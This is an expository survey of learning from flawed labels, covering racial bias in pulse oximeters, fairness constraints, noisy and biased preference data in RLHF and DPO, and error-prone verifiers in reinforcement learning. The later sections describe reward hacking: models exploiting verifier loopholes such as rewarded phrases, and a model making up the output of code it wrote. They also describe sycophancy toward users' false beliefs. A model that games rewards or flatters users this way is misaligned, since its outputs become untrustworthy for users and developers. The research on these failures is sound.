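A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Doctors can check the reading against a sample of arterial blood. If the reading looks acceptable but the sample shows a dangerously low level, the patient has occult hypoxemia, commonly defined as a reading of 92% to 96% with a true level below 88%.

Among patients receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020, 11.7% of the blood samples from Black patients with readings in this range showed low oxygen that the readings had missed, compared with 3.6% of those from white patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

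Pulse oximeters also make larger errors for Black children than for white children. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports that the devices missed low oxygen in 9.6% of measurements for Black patients and 5.8% for white patients. They overestimated oxygen by an average of 4.3 percentage points for Black children and 3.5 for white children. The relative difference in missed cases was therefore much larger than the gap of less than one point in average error might suggest.

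*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same pattern on general wards in US veterans' hospitals. Readings there were also less precise for Black patients, so subtracting a fixed amount from each reading would not remove the whole difference.

The clinical effects are less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review, concludes that hidden low oxygen is probably most common among Black patients, and probably also more common among Asian, Latino and Indigenous patients than among white patients. Patients with hidden low oxygen tend to do worse, but the review found too little evidence to say firmly how much the condition contributes to differences in outcomes between groups.

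These studies mostly rely on recorded race, which is a rough guide to skin tone. They also include only patients whose doctors ordered an arterial blood test, so the rates may not apply to people who use an oximeter at home.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test their devices on people with a range of skin tones. A study of the agency's clearance summaries, described in Sleep Review, found that only 25% of those since 2016 contained any term related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. A manufacturer may have carried out tests that the summary omits, but buyers can't tell from the summary whether it did.

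According to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters*, the agency warned patients and doctors in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect readings, and in 2022 it helped start two studies that measure pigmentation directly. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance that, by its own account, asks for more participants in clinical tests and for two measures of their skin tone, one judged by eye against a scale and one calculated. MedTech Dive reported that the agency also wants manufacturers to re-evaluate devices it has already cleared. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that completing it was among the agency's second-tier priorities for the coming fiscal year.

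### Why ordinary validation misses these errors

Developers usually choose between models by testing how well each predicts labels held back from training. If those labels contain the same systematic error as the training labels, models that reproduce the error score better. In Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison of three models, the patients selected by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the illness model. A developer validating on costs would therefore have preferred the cost model, which selected the fewest Black patients.

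Training on the same costs with a robust method such as Co-Teaching would not have exposed the problem. Lower spending on a whole group of patients is a regular pattern that a model can learn, and nothing in the cost data identifies it as an error.

The same would happen if a hospital trained a program to warn of low oxygen and took the labels from oximeters. A patient with a reading of 94% and a true level of 86% would count as normal in both the training and the test data, so the test would score the program as correct when it missed the case.

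Labels from blood samples would help, but an average could still hide the difference between groups. In the Michigan data, 5.3% of samples with readings of 92% to 96% showed hidden low oxygen. A program given only the fact that a reading fell in this range would learn to assign every patient a risk of 5.3%. That is correct on average, but it is less than half the rate for Black patients and about one and a half times the rate for white patients. To estimate the risk more accurately for each group, the program would need information related to skin tone.

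Studies of deployed systems can establish that an error exists and how large it is, but they do not normally show how a different learning algorithm would have performed. Obermeyer and colleagues trained their three models the same way, so they compared labels rather than training methods. The oximeter studies compared a device with a blood test and trained no models at all.

### Separate flip rates for each group

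If label errors depend only on a person's group and true class, a learner can apply the loss correction of Natarajan and colleagues with separate flip rates for each group. Suppose a test never gives a false positive but misses 10% of the cases of a disease in one group and 40% in another. If the groups have equally many cases, the pooled miss rate is 25%.

| | True chance of disease | Chance of a positive test | Corrected with the pooled rate | Corrected with the group's rate |
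|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in the first group | 47% | 42.3% | 56.4% | 47% |
| Patient in the second group | 60% | 36% | 48% | 60% |

The learner wrongly predicts that the first patient has the disease and that the second is healthy when it uses the pooled rate, but it gets both right when it uses separate rates.

The learner must know each group's flip rates. A hospital could estimate them by checking some labels in each group, but small groups provide few cases. With 100 confirmed cases, an estimated miss rate of 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The correction also fails if errors vary within a group, for instance because the test is less accurate in older people.

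### Fairness constraints that correct biased labels

A fairness constraint requires a classifier to treat groups alike in some specified respect. Such constraints normally reduce accuracy on the training data. Blum and Stangl (2019) showed in *Recovering from Biased Data* that these constraints can increase accuracy on correct data when the training data are biased against one group.

Suppose an employer trains a program on past decisions about applicants from groups A and B. Given the available features, the best possible classifier accepts half of each group and misclassifies 20% of each group. The labels for group A are correct, but the employer has recorded a random 40% of the suitable applicants in group B as unsuitable. Of the group B applicants the best classifier accepts, 80% are suitable, but only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% are labeled suitable. ERM therefore rejects everyone in group B.

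The equal opportunity constraint requires the classifier to accept the same share of suitable applicants in both groups. The learner can check this only against the flawed labels, but the best classifier still satisfies the constraint. The employer mislabelled suitable applicants at random, so the classifier accepts 80% of those still labelled suitable in group B, the same share as in group A. To satisfy the constraint, a classifier that rejects all of group B would also have to reject all of group A, which would conflict with many correct labels.

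Let r be group B's share of the population, η the error rate of the best classifier on correct labels, and ν the share of suitable applicants in group B with a wrong label. For this kind of bias, ERM with the constraint recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

In the example, if group B makes up a quarter of the population, the condition holds for every ν below 1. If group B makes up half, the condition fails once ν exceeds 0.75, and the classifier with the fewest apparent mistakes then rejects everyone in both groups.

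Blum and Stangl also considered data from which some members of group B are missing, at rates that depend on their true label. They compared equal opportunity with equalised odds and reweighting. Equalised odds requires the two groups to have equal acceptance rates among suitable applicants and among unsuitable ones. Reweighting gives more weight to people labelled suitable in group B until their share of the group matches that in group A. The table shows which methods can recover the best classifier. Equal opportunity and equalised odds also need conditions like the one above.

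| Method | Suitable people missing | Wrong labels | Both, with either class missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalised odds fails when labels are wrong because suitable applicants labelled "unsuitable" count as false positives when the best classifier accepts them. The constraint then rules out that classifier.

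Reweighting works in the original example. Only 30% of group B has the label "suitable", compared with 50% of group A, so each "suitable" label in group B gets a weight of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The method fails when two biases cancel out in the overall share of "suitable" labels. Suppose a quarter of group B is suitable, but half of those people are labelled unsuitable and two-thirds of the unsuitable people are missing from the data. A quarter of the remaining labels are still "suitable", so reweighting changes nothing.

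Another constraint, demographic parity, requires the program to accept equal shares of both groups. It fails when suitable people are missing from the data, but Blum and Stangl's rejection of it seems too broad when the only errors are wrong labels. These errors leave the features unchanged, so the best classifier still accepts half of each group. In their model, demographic parity then recovers that classifier under the same condition as equal opportunity.

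All these results assume unlimited data, correct data for group A, and the same share of truly suitable people in both groups. They also assume that errors in group B do not depend on other features. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result for equal opportunity to any data distribution, provided that the best classifier in the set is fair and robust.

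The assumption that high need is equally common in both groups would not suit the health-care algorithm. Black patients in that study had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients on average, although their costs were only 12% higher. Reweighting the data to match the assumption would still understate Black patients' need. For oximeters, the errors are in the features, which are assumed to be correct in the model.

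### Errors aimed at one group in 15 datasets

To compare algorithms under group-dependent errors, researchers have to add the errors themselves. Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025), in *Fault Lines*, did this with 22 classifiers and 15 datasets on subjects such as income, hospital stays and voting. They flipped labels at random in one set of runs, and in another flipped 30% of the labels within one group, mainly in one direction. In the hypertension data, for example, they changed labels only for people in poverty who had the condition. They drew on research about real disparities to choose the groups.

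The group errors affected only about 7% of all labels on average, but they reduced the AUC of ResNet, a neural network, by 4.4%, nearly as much as random errors at rates of 30% to 40%. The paper shows a direct comparison at equal overall rates for one classifier, CatBoost, on the hypertension data, where accuracy fell noticeably faster with group errors.

The gap between groups in classifiers' true positive rates also grew, by 0.216 on average, or about 22 percentage points. Overall performance often did not reflect this. On the unemployment data, accuracy stayed at about 97%, while the gap for logistic regression reached 0.79. Jackson and colleagues also report increases of up to 700% in some measures of unfairness, but such percentages can be large because the original gap was small.

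No type of classifier was reliably safe. A transformer for tabular data had a higher best AUC than the boosting program XGBoost on 10 of 13 datasets with group errors, and its average loss of AUC was a third smaller. However, its results varied much more with its settings, and a user with only flawed validation labels might not find good settings.

The study also tested classifiers with fairness constraints, specifying in advance which features the errors followed. The most stable one, FairEG, lost only 0.8% to 3.6% of its AUC, but its AUC on clean data was already about 24% below CatBoost's. Another, FairGS, became much less fair under equalised odds, and the gap between groups in its true positive rate grew by 169%. Demographic parity was generally more stable than equalised odds, which fits the theory for wrong labels, although the datasets do not meet all of its assumptions. Jackson and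 colleagues did not test equal opportunity as a constraint, so their results do not show how well Blum and Stangl's preferred remedy works on such data.

A constraint helped only if it covered the group with the wrong labels, and the harm could also appear in other groups. In one test on hospital readmissions, wrong labels were more common among older patients, but the gap in error rates was larger for patients aged 30 to 40. In Chen and colleagues' census experiment, wrong labels outside a group also harmed predictions for that group.

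## Preference labels used to train language models

For many prompts, no program can check whether a language model's answer is good. Developers therefore ask a rater, either a person or another model, to choose between two answers, and they train on these choices. Errors are common. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites error rates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers and similar rates for model raters.

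### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual model of these choices, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each answer a reward r. For a prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a ≻ b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If a's reward is higher by 1, raters choose it 73% of the time. A clean label is a choice made with these probabilities, so two careful raters can disagree without either making an error.

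In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a network that estimates r. For each pair in which the rater chose a, they minimise −ln σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)). They then train the language model to write answers with a high reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model π₀. The ideal result is a model π that satisfies

r(x, a) = β ln[π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] + a term that is the same for every answer to x.

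Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, puts this expression into the reward model's loss. The last term cancels, so developers can train the language model on the choices, without a reward model.

### Robust DPO

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance reverses each choice with the same probability ε < 1/2. Write ℓ(a, b) for the DPO loss when the rater chose a over b. Their corrected loss is

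ℓ̂(a, b) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(a, b) − ε ℓ(b, a)] / (1 − 2ε).

This loss applies the correction for class-dependent errors with both flip rates set to ε, so its average over the random flips equals the uncorrected loss on the clean preference label.

The guarantee concerns the reward that the trained model earns. With high probability, its expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of order

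√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n),

where n is the number of pairs and d the number of trained parameters. The factor κ is small if the starting model's answers cover the relevant features well, and γ depends on how large the reward differences can be. As in Angluin and Laird's theorem, the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)².

This bound applies to models in which only the last layer is trained. When the whole neural network is trained, the bound on the parameters includes a term that more data does not remove. The proof also assumes that ε is known, but in practice it was tuned by cross-validation.

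In the main experiment, GPT-2 completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. 40% of the preference labels used for training were reversed at random. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88. Robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels.

In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that developers cannot know the exact flip rate. Their loss needs only an upper bound on that rate, but the proof assumes that one answer in each pair is certainly better. Suppose careful raters would split 70 to 30 on a pair and no labels are wrong. With a bound of 30%, the loss is lowest when the model is completely certain of the majority's choice.

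### A bias that every rater shares

Suppose that all raters share the same bias toward longer answers. For one pair, unbiased raters would choose the shorter answer 60% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2. The bias triples the odds of the longer answer, so the odds of the shorter one fall to 1 to 2. Accidental clicks then reverse a random 10% of the choices.

| Stage | Chance that the shorter answer wins |
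|---|---|
| Unbiased choices | 60% |
| With the length bias | 33.3% |
| With the length bias and 10% random flips | 36.7% |
| After correction with ε = 10% | 33.3% |
| After correction with ε = 20% | 27.8% |

With the right flip rate, the correction removes the effect of accidental clicks but leaves the bias unchanged. A higher ε makes the result worse, because the correction always moves a probability away from one half, and here the labels are already on the wrong side of one half. Adding raters with the same bias would only make the estimate of the 33.3% more precise.

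No other analysis of the votes can recover the 60% either, because unbiased raters would vote the same way if the longer answer really were better, with odds of 2 to 1. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove this in general. Adding a constant to the reward of every long answer and subtracting it from every rater's bias leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. We can still estimate differences between raters from the votes, such as one rater's odds for long answers being three times another's, but we can't tell which of the two is unbiased.

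Training can greatly amplify such a bias. In the ideal DPO solution, a reward bonus of ln 3 multiplies the odds of writing the longer of two otherwise equal answers by 3^(1/β), which is about 59,000 when β = 0.1. Real training usually stops well before this point, but a moderate bias in the preference labels can still lead the model to write the longer answer almost every time.

### The evidence for tolerance

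Preference training tolerates random errors well. Gao and colleagues trained a model with 770 million parameters to write summaries and dialogue, using a larger reward model to define the correct choices. Even when 45% of the choices were wrong, the reward model rated the trained model's answers above the starting model's more than half the time. Adding 10 percentage points of errors lowered this win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

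*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) likewise reports that reward models kept their accuracy until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped, although their predicted probabilities moved towards one half. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a small language model trained with its method on data with up to 30% of choices reversed beat one trained with ordinary DPO on the original choices, with win rates of 53% to 55%.

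Gao and colleagues studied three types of label error and concluded that the error rate matters but the type does not. The first type was random flips, the second made errors more common on close pairs, and the third added random errors to the scores of both answers. None of the three consistently favoured one feature of an answer, and all three leave the better answer more likely to win, unlike the length bias in the example.

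### Experiments with patterned errors

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, compared several patterns of reversed choices in HH-RLHF, a large set of dialogues from Anthropic in which raters compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters after reversing either a random share of the training choices or a selected 30% of them. The table shows how often the smaller model disagreed on test pairs with a model trained on the original choices.

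| Reversed choices | Disagreement with the original model |
|---|---|
| Random 10% | 11% |
| Random 30% | 20% |
| The 30% with the clearest preferences | 23% |
| The 30% with the closest preferences | 40% |
| Random 50% | 44% |

Reversing the closest pairs did almost as much damage as making all the labels random. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. Oyen and colleagues found the opposite pattern on artificial points, where errors far from the boundary were the most harmful. The two results at least show that knowing the errors are on hard examples isn't enough to predict the harm.

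Wu also warns that measuring accuracy alone misses damage. Randomly flipping 16% of the labels for the smaller model, or 33% for the larger, halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers but changed accuracy little. Part of this shrinkage is harmless, because for close pairs a random flip rate of 25% would halve even a perfect learner's reward gaps without changing which answer has the higher reward.

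A method built for noisy preferences can fail when the errors follow a rule. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested Dr.DPO, which aims to limit the influence of unreliable pairs. With 20% random flips, its length-adjusted win rate on a common benchmark was 27.4%, against 25.1% for a standard method. On HH-RLHF, they also reversed choices according to length so that shorter answers seemed better. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr.DPO was then less accurate than ordinary DPO. Their own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose preference weakens most under a small unfavourable change to the model, remained the most accurate.

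Ferrara and colleagues introduced a bias unrelated to answer quality. They ended each answer with a first name and simulated 60 raters. The raters' average bias raised the odds of preferring an answer signed with a woman's name by a factor of about 2.7, and did the same for names common among Black Americans. The starting model used each group of names about half the time. After DPO, a model with 500 million parameters gave women's names a probability of 96% and names common among Black Americans 99%, although a third of the raters were biased against the latter. A method based on detecting disagreement between groups of raters removed only 4% to 18% of these shifts across two models.

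### Biases of human and model raters

Real raters favour longer answers too. Ferrara and colleagues also analysed 30,847 choices by 227 people. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, people chose the longer one about 73% of the time. Training the small model on these choices with DPO lengthened its average answer from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words).

Some of the preference for longer answers may be justified. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detail and detailed answers tend to be longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two ways of making rewards less dependent on length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer.

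To separate style from content, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to rewrite answers so that the versions differed mainly in one feature. They tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges on 100 prompts per feature, and compared the models' choices with the majority choice of three people. The reward models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

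People largely shared the judges' preference for lists, but not their preference for flattery. The judges chose the version that excessively agreed with the user about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with models can therefore add a bias. In Wu's study of 15 language models, judges usually changed their choice when a user merely said that the other answer was much better. The median rate of switching was 91% across the 13 models with a valid test.

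In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) generated 64 answers to each prompt that agreed with a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, agreement with the false belief became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

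There is less evidence on confident tone. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that leading reward models still have problems with overconfidence, length and agreement. It also warns that a reward model may favour the writing style of the language model it was built from.

People may not hold their preferences firmly. Wu asked 50 people to compare answers and then, in 200 cases, showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They did not object in 91% of these cases, and many defended the answer they had rejected. An ordinary annotation system would have recorded their original choice, so this does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong. A more relevant result is that the participants agreed with only 56% of the existing HH-RLHF labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some inconsistencies of this kind depend systematically on task conditions,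 but concedes that they may be rare in real datasets and have a negligible effect on the trained models.

### Methods that model the bias

BA-DPO, the method of Ferrara and colleagues, adds a bias term to the DPO loss:

−ln σ(u + θ(δ_a − δ_b)).

u is the usual DPO reward gap between the chosen answer a and the rejected answer b, δ is 1 for an answer with the suspected feature and 0 otherwise, and θ is the strength of the raters' bias. If the suspected feature is length, a pair changes the model less when the long answer wins, because the bias explains part of the win, and more when the short answer wins. In the worked example, θ = ln 3 would turn the observed odds of 1 to 2 back into 3 to 2.

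Since the votes do not determine θ, the developer has to supply the missing information. By default, training starts with θ = 0 and tends to attribute the shared preference to bias, which keeps the feature about as common as in the starting model. The developer can instead set a target, such as equal use of both groups of names. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a small set of choices by raters known to be unbiased could also determine the level.

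With the default, BA-DPO reduced the probability of women's names from 96% to 55% in the small model, and removed about half of the lengthening that real raters caused. The method needs a feature that a program can detect in each answer, and needs raters' identities only to estimate their individual biases. It does not remove a bias that nobody has specified. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that emotional strain may change what raters reward, and this effect would therefore stay in the model.

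Correcting for one feature can also push the model towards another. Ferrara and colleagues tested R-DPO, which penalises length, at its published strength. It cut answers to 138 tokens, but the share with formatting such as headings or bold type rose to 70%, compared with 58% in the starting model and 62% after ordinary DPO.

Other methods need different information:

- *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, and needs to know which features might influence the flips.
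- Bharadwaj and colleagues add training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature loses. They need a list of biases and a model that can rewrite answers without changing their content. This reduced the reward model's disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.
- *Patterning in Practice* (2026) changes the weight of each training pair, guided by a benchmark that separates style from correctness.
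- *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) leaves the training data alone and adjusts the finished reward model, using a numerical measure of each bias, such as the number of exclamation marks.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps such agreement from becoming more common than in the starting model. To apply the penalty, a developer must know which prompts contain false beliefs and have a program that detects agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, since a politely evasive or selectively framed answer can endorse a belief without stating it.

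## Automatic checkers used as rewards in reinforcement learning

A program can check many of a language model's answers in mathematics and programming by comparing the final number with an answer key or running the model's code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a program, called the verifier, in place of human raters. The model writes answers, the verifier marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the accepted answers more likely.

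A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. These are like the rates at which labels are flipped in each class of a two-class dataset. But in reinforcement learning the examples are the model's own answers, so training changes which examples the verifier checks.

### Rewards relative to the group

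Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of a widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in four steps:

1. The model samples several answers to the same question.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
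4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the verifier accepts one answer out of four, that answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. If it accepts all four or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Suppose a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, even if the answer is wrong. If 2% of the model's wrong answers contain the phrase, the false-positive rate is 2%. Training rewards these answers, so the phrase may become more common. Once every answer contains it, the false-positive rate is 100%, even though the verifier has not changed. In a fixed dataset, by contrast, the error rate stays the same however long training lasts.

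### Error rates of real verifiers

In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. One of these studies compared two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, for instance because they fail to recognise that "0.5" equals "1/2". In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Acceptance also depends heavily on the settings, as four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different ways. On general science questions, rule-based checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

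Software tests more often err by accepting incorrect programs, because they cover only some of the cases that a program has to handle. An automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. But verifiers of the same type can err in either direction. When language models wrote the tests for repairs, 61.9% of the tests rejected the correct repair. One model trained to score answers accepted only 2% of wrong ones but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

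Researchers measured most of these rates on fixed collections of answers, so the rates may not hold during training. In one study, a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

### Random errors and the sign of J

Rad and colleagues first assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − FNR and a wrong one earns FPR, where FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. The difference is

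J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

Class-dependent errors shrink the signal in a labelled dataset by the same factor. The factor is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

Let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. For large groups and small training steps, Rad and colleagues derive

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the speed of training and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor apart from J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

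- If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer and the model learns.
- If J is zero, the rewards push the model in neither direction, and its accuracy only drifts.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers become more common until accuracy collapses.

Random errors with a positive J therefore slow learning but do not change the final accuracy, which the paper calls "rate, not fate". There are two exceptions. If the model never produces a correct answer, training has no correct answers to reinforce. And if developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, training settles at a point that depends on J, so the errors also lower the final accuracy.

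To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on about 10,000 Python problems. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt. The table shows the results after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
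| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed at zero, as the theory predicts. But the runs with errors were still behind the error-free run when training stopped, so the experiment did not show that they would reach its accuracy.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, possibly because of the division by σ. When the model solves few problems and the verifier makes only false negatives, rewards are rare, so each one stands out from its group. At a starting accuracy of 12.8%, the formula gives a signal 2.3 times as strong with 70% false negatives as with 70% false positives. For groups of eight answers, the size used in the experiment, the ratio is only about 1.25. Near perfect accuracy, the theory predicts that false negatives do more harm,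 because p falls as 1/t² without them and as 1/t with them.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates on programming tasks. The best test score was 0.878 with 50% false positives and 5% false negatives, and 0.896 with 5% false positives and 50% false negatives. They caution that such differences do not establish a general rule. Exchanging the rates also changes the verifier's overall accuracy unless half of the answers are correct, and almost all the results came from single runs.

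### Tolerance of flipped rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, chose questions at random and reversed their rewards, so that training rewarded every wrong answer to those questions and no correct one. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen-2.5-7B still improved from 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Training failed at 50%, where J is zero. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% with only 30% of questions flipped, although J was still 0.4, so a positive J does not guarantee that training will succeed in practice.

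A second experiment makes the high tolerance less impressive. Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to", without checking the answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined as the answers became so long that the model ran out of space. Most of the rise from 5% therefore did not depend on correct rewards, and Lv and colleagues conclude that training mainly brought out a reasoning ability the model already had. Peak accuracy was 5.6 percentage points higher with correct rewards than with phrase rewards, but only 1.8 points higher when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions. By this rough comparison, flipping removed about two-thirds of the benefit of checking answers.

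Even random rewards can seem to work. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the test problems may have been in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. This matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

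The setup also affects how much harm random errors do. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of individual answers to do little harm, but Plesner and colleagues found the opposite. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2. In another study, where training penalised moving away from the starting model, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

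### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (May 2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested errors that a model can learn to trigger or avoid. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly. This let them add chosen errors to a perfect verifier and still measure the model's true accuracy throughout training.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers per question. They then tested the models on 500 other questions. Before training, the models had answered 20.6% and 16.2% of such questions correctly.

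| Errors added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
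| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer that names a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but eventually approaches the normal level. In a plateau, it stops rising too early, and in a collapse, it falls. A delay is not always easy to distinguish from a plateau. For example, OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points behind after training with 50% random false negatives.

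The two rewarded words had such different effects because the model also changed how it answered. Rewarding the polite word led it to begin its answers politely and otherwise calculate as before, but rewarding the name of the programming language led it to write code and then make up the code's output.

The J formula helps explain both results when applied separately to the answers that contain the rewarded word. The verifier accepts all of these answers, right or wrong, so J is 0 for them, while it is 1 for all other answers. The word becomes more common because it guarantees a reward. Once nearly every answer contains it, the rewards no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the model keeps whatever accuracy it has when it uses the word. Unlike in the X-ray archive, where the scans with misleading labels were always a tenth of the data, in RLVR the model can move almost all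 of its answers into the region where the verifier fails.

The same happened with the 10% tolerance. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and learning stalled.

These results held across three repetitions and two other training algorithms, and a model with 32 billion parameters showed the same three outcomes. They did depend on the starting model, however. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never mentioned the programming language, so it never triggered the error and it learned normally. But when the verifier accepted approximate answers, this model's accuracy collapsed at most of the tolerances tested, whereas the other models' accuracy only plateaued.

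### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues proposed a measure, conditional advantage, to predict which rewarded phrases cause a collapse. Let Sₜ be the set of answers that contain the phrase t, and let A*(y) be the advantage that answer y would have with a perfect verifier. Then

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over the answers y in Sₜ.

For example, if two of four answers are correct, the correct ones each have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones has a conditional advantage of (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33. Rewarding this phrase would favour answers that are usually wrong.

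Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B once for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a verifier that accepted every answer containing the phrase. At the start of training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of answers. The table shows four examples.

| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the prompt's instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
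| An announcement of a check | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| Wording used when adding a number | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| Wording used for the first addition | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

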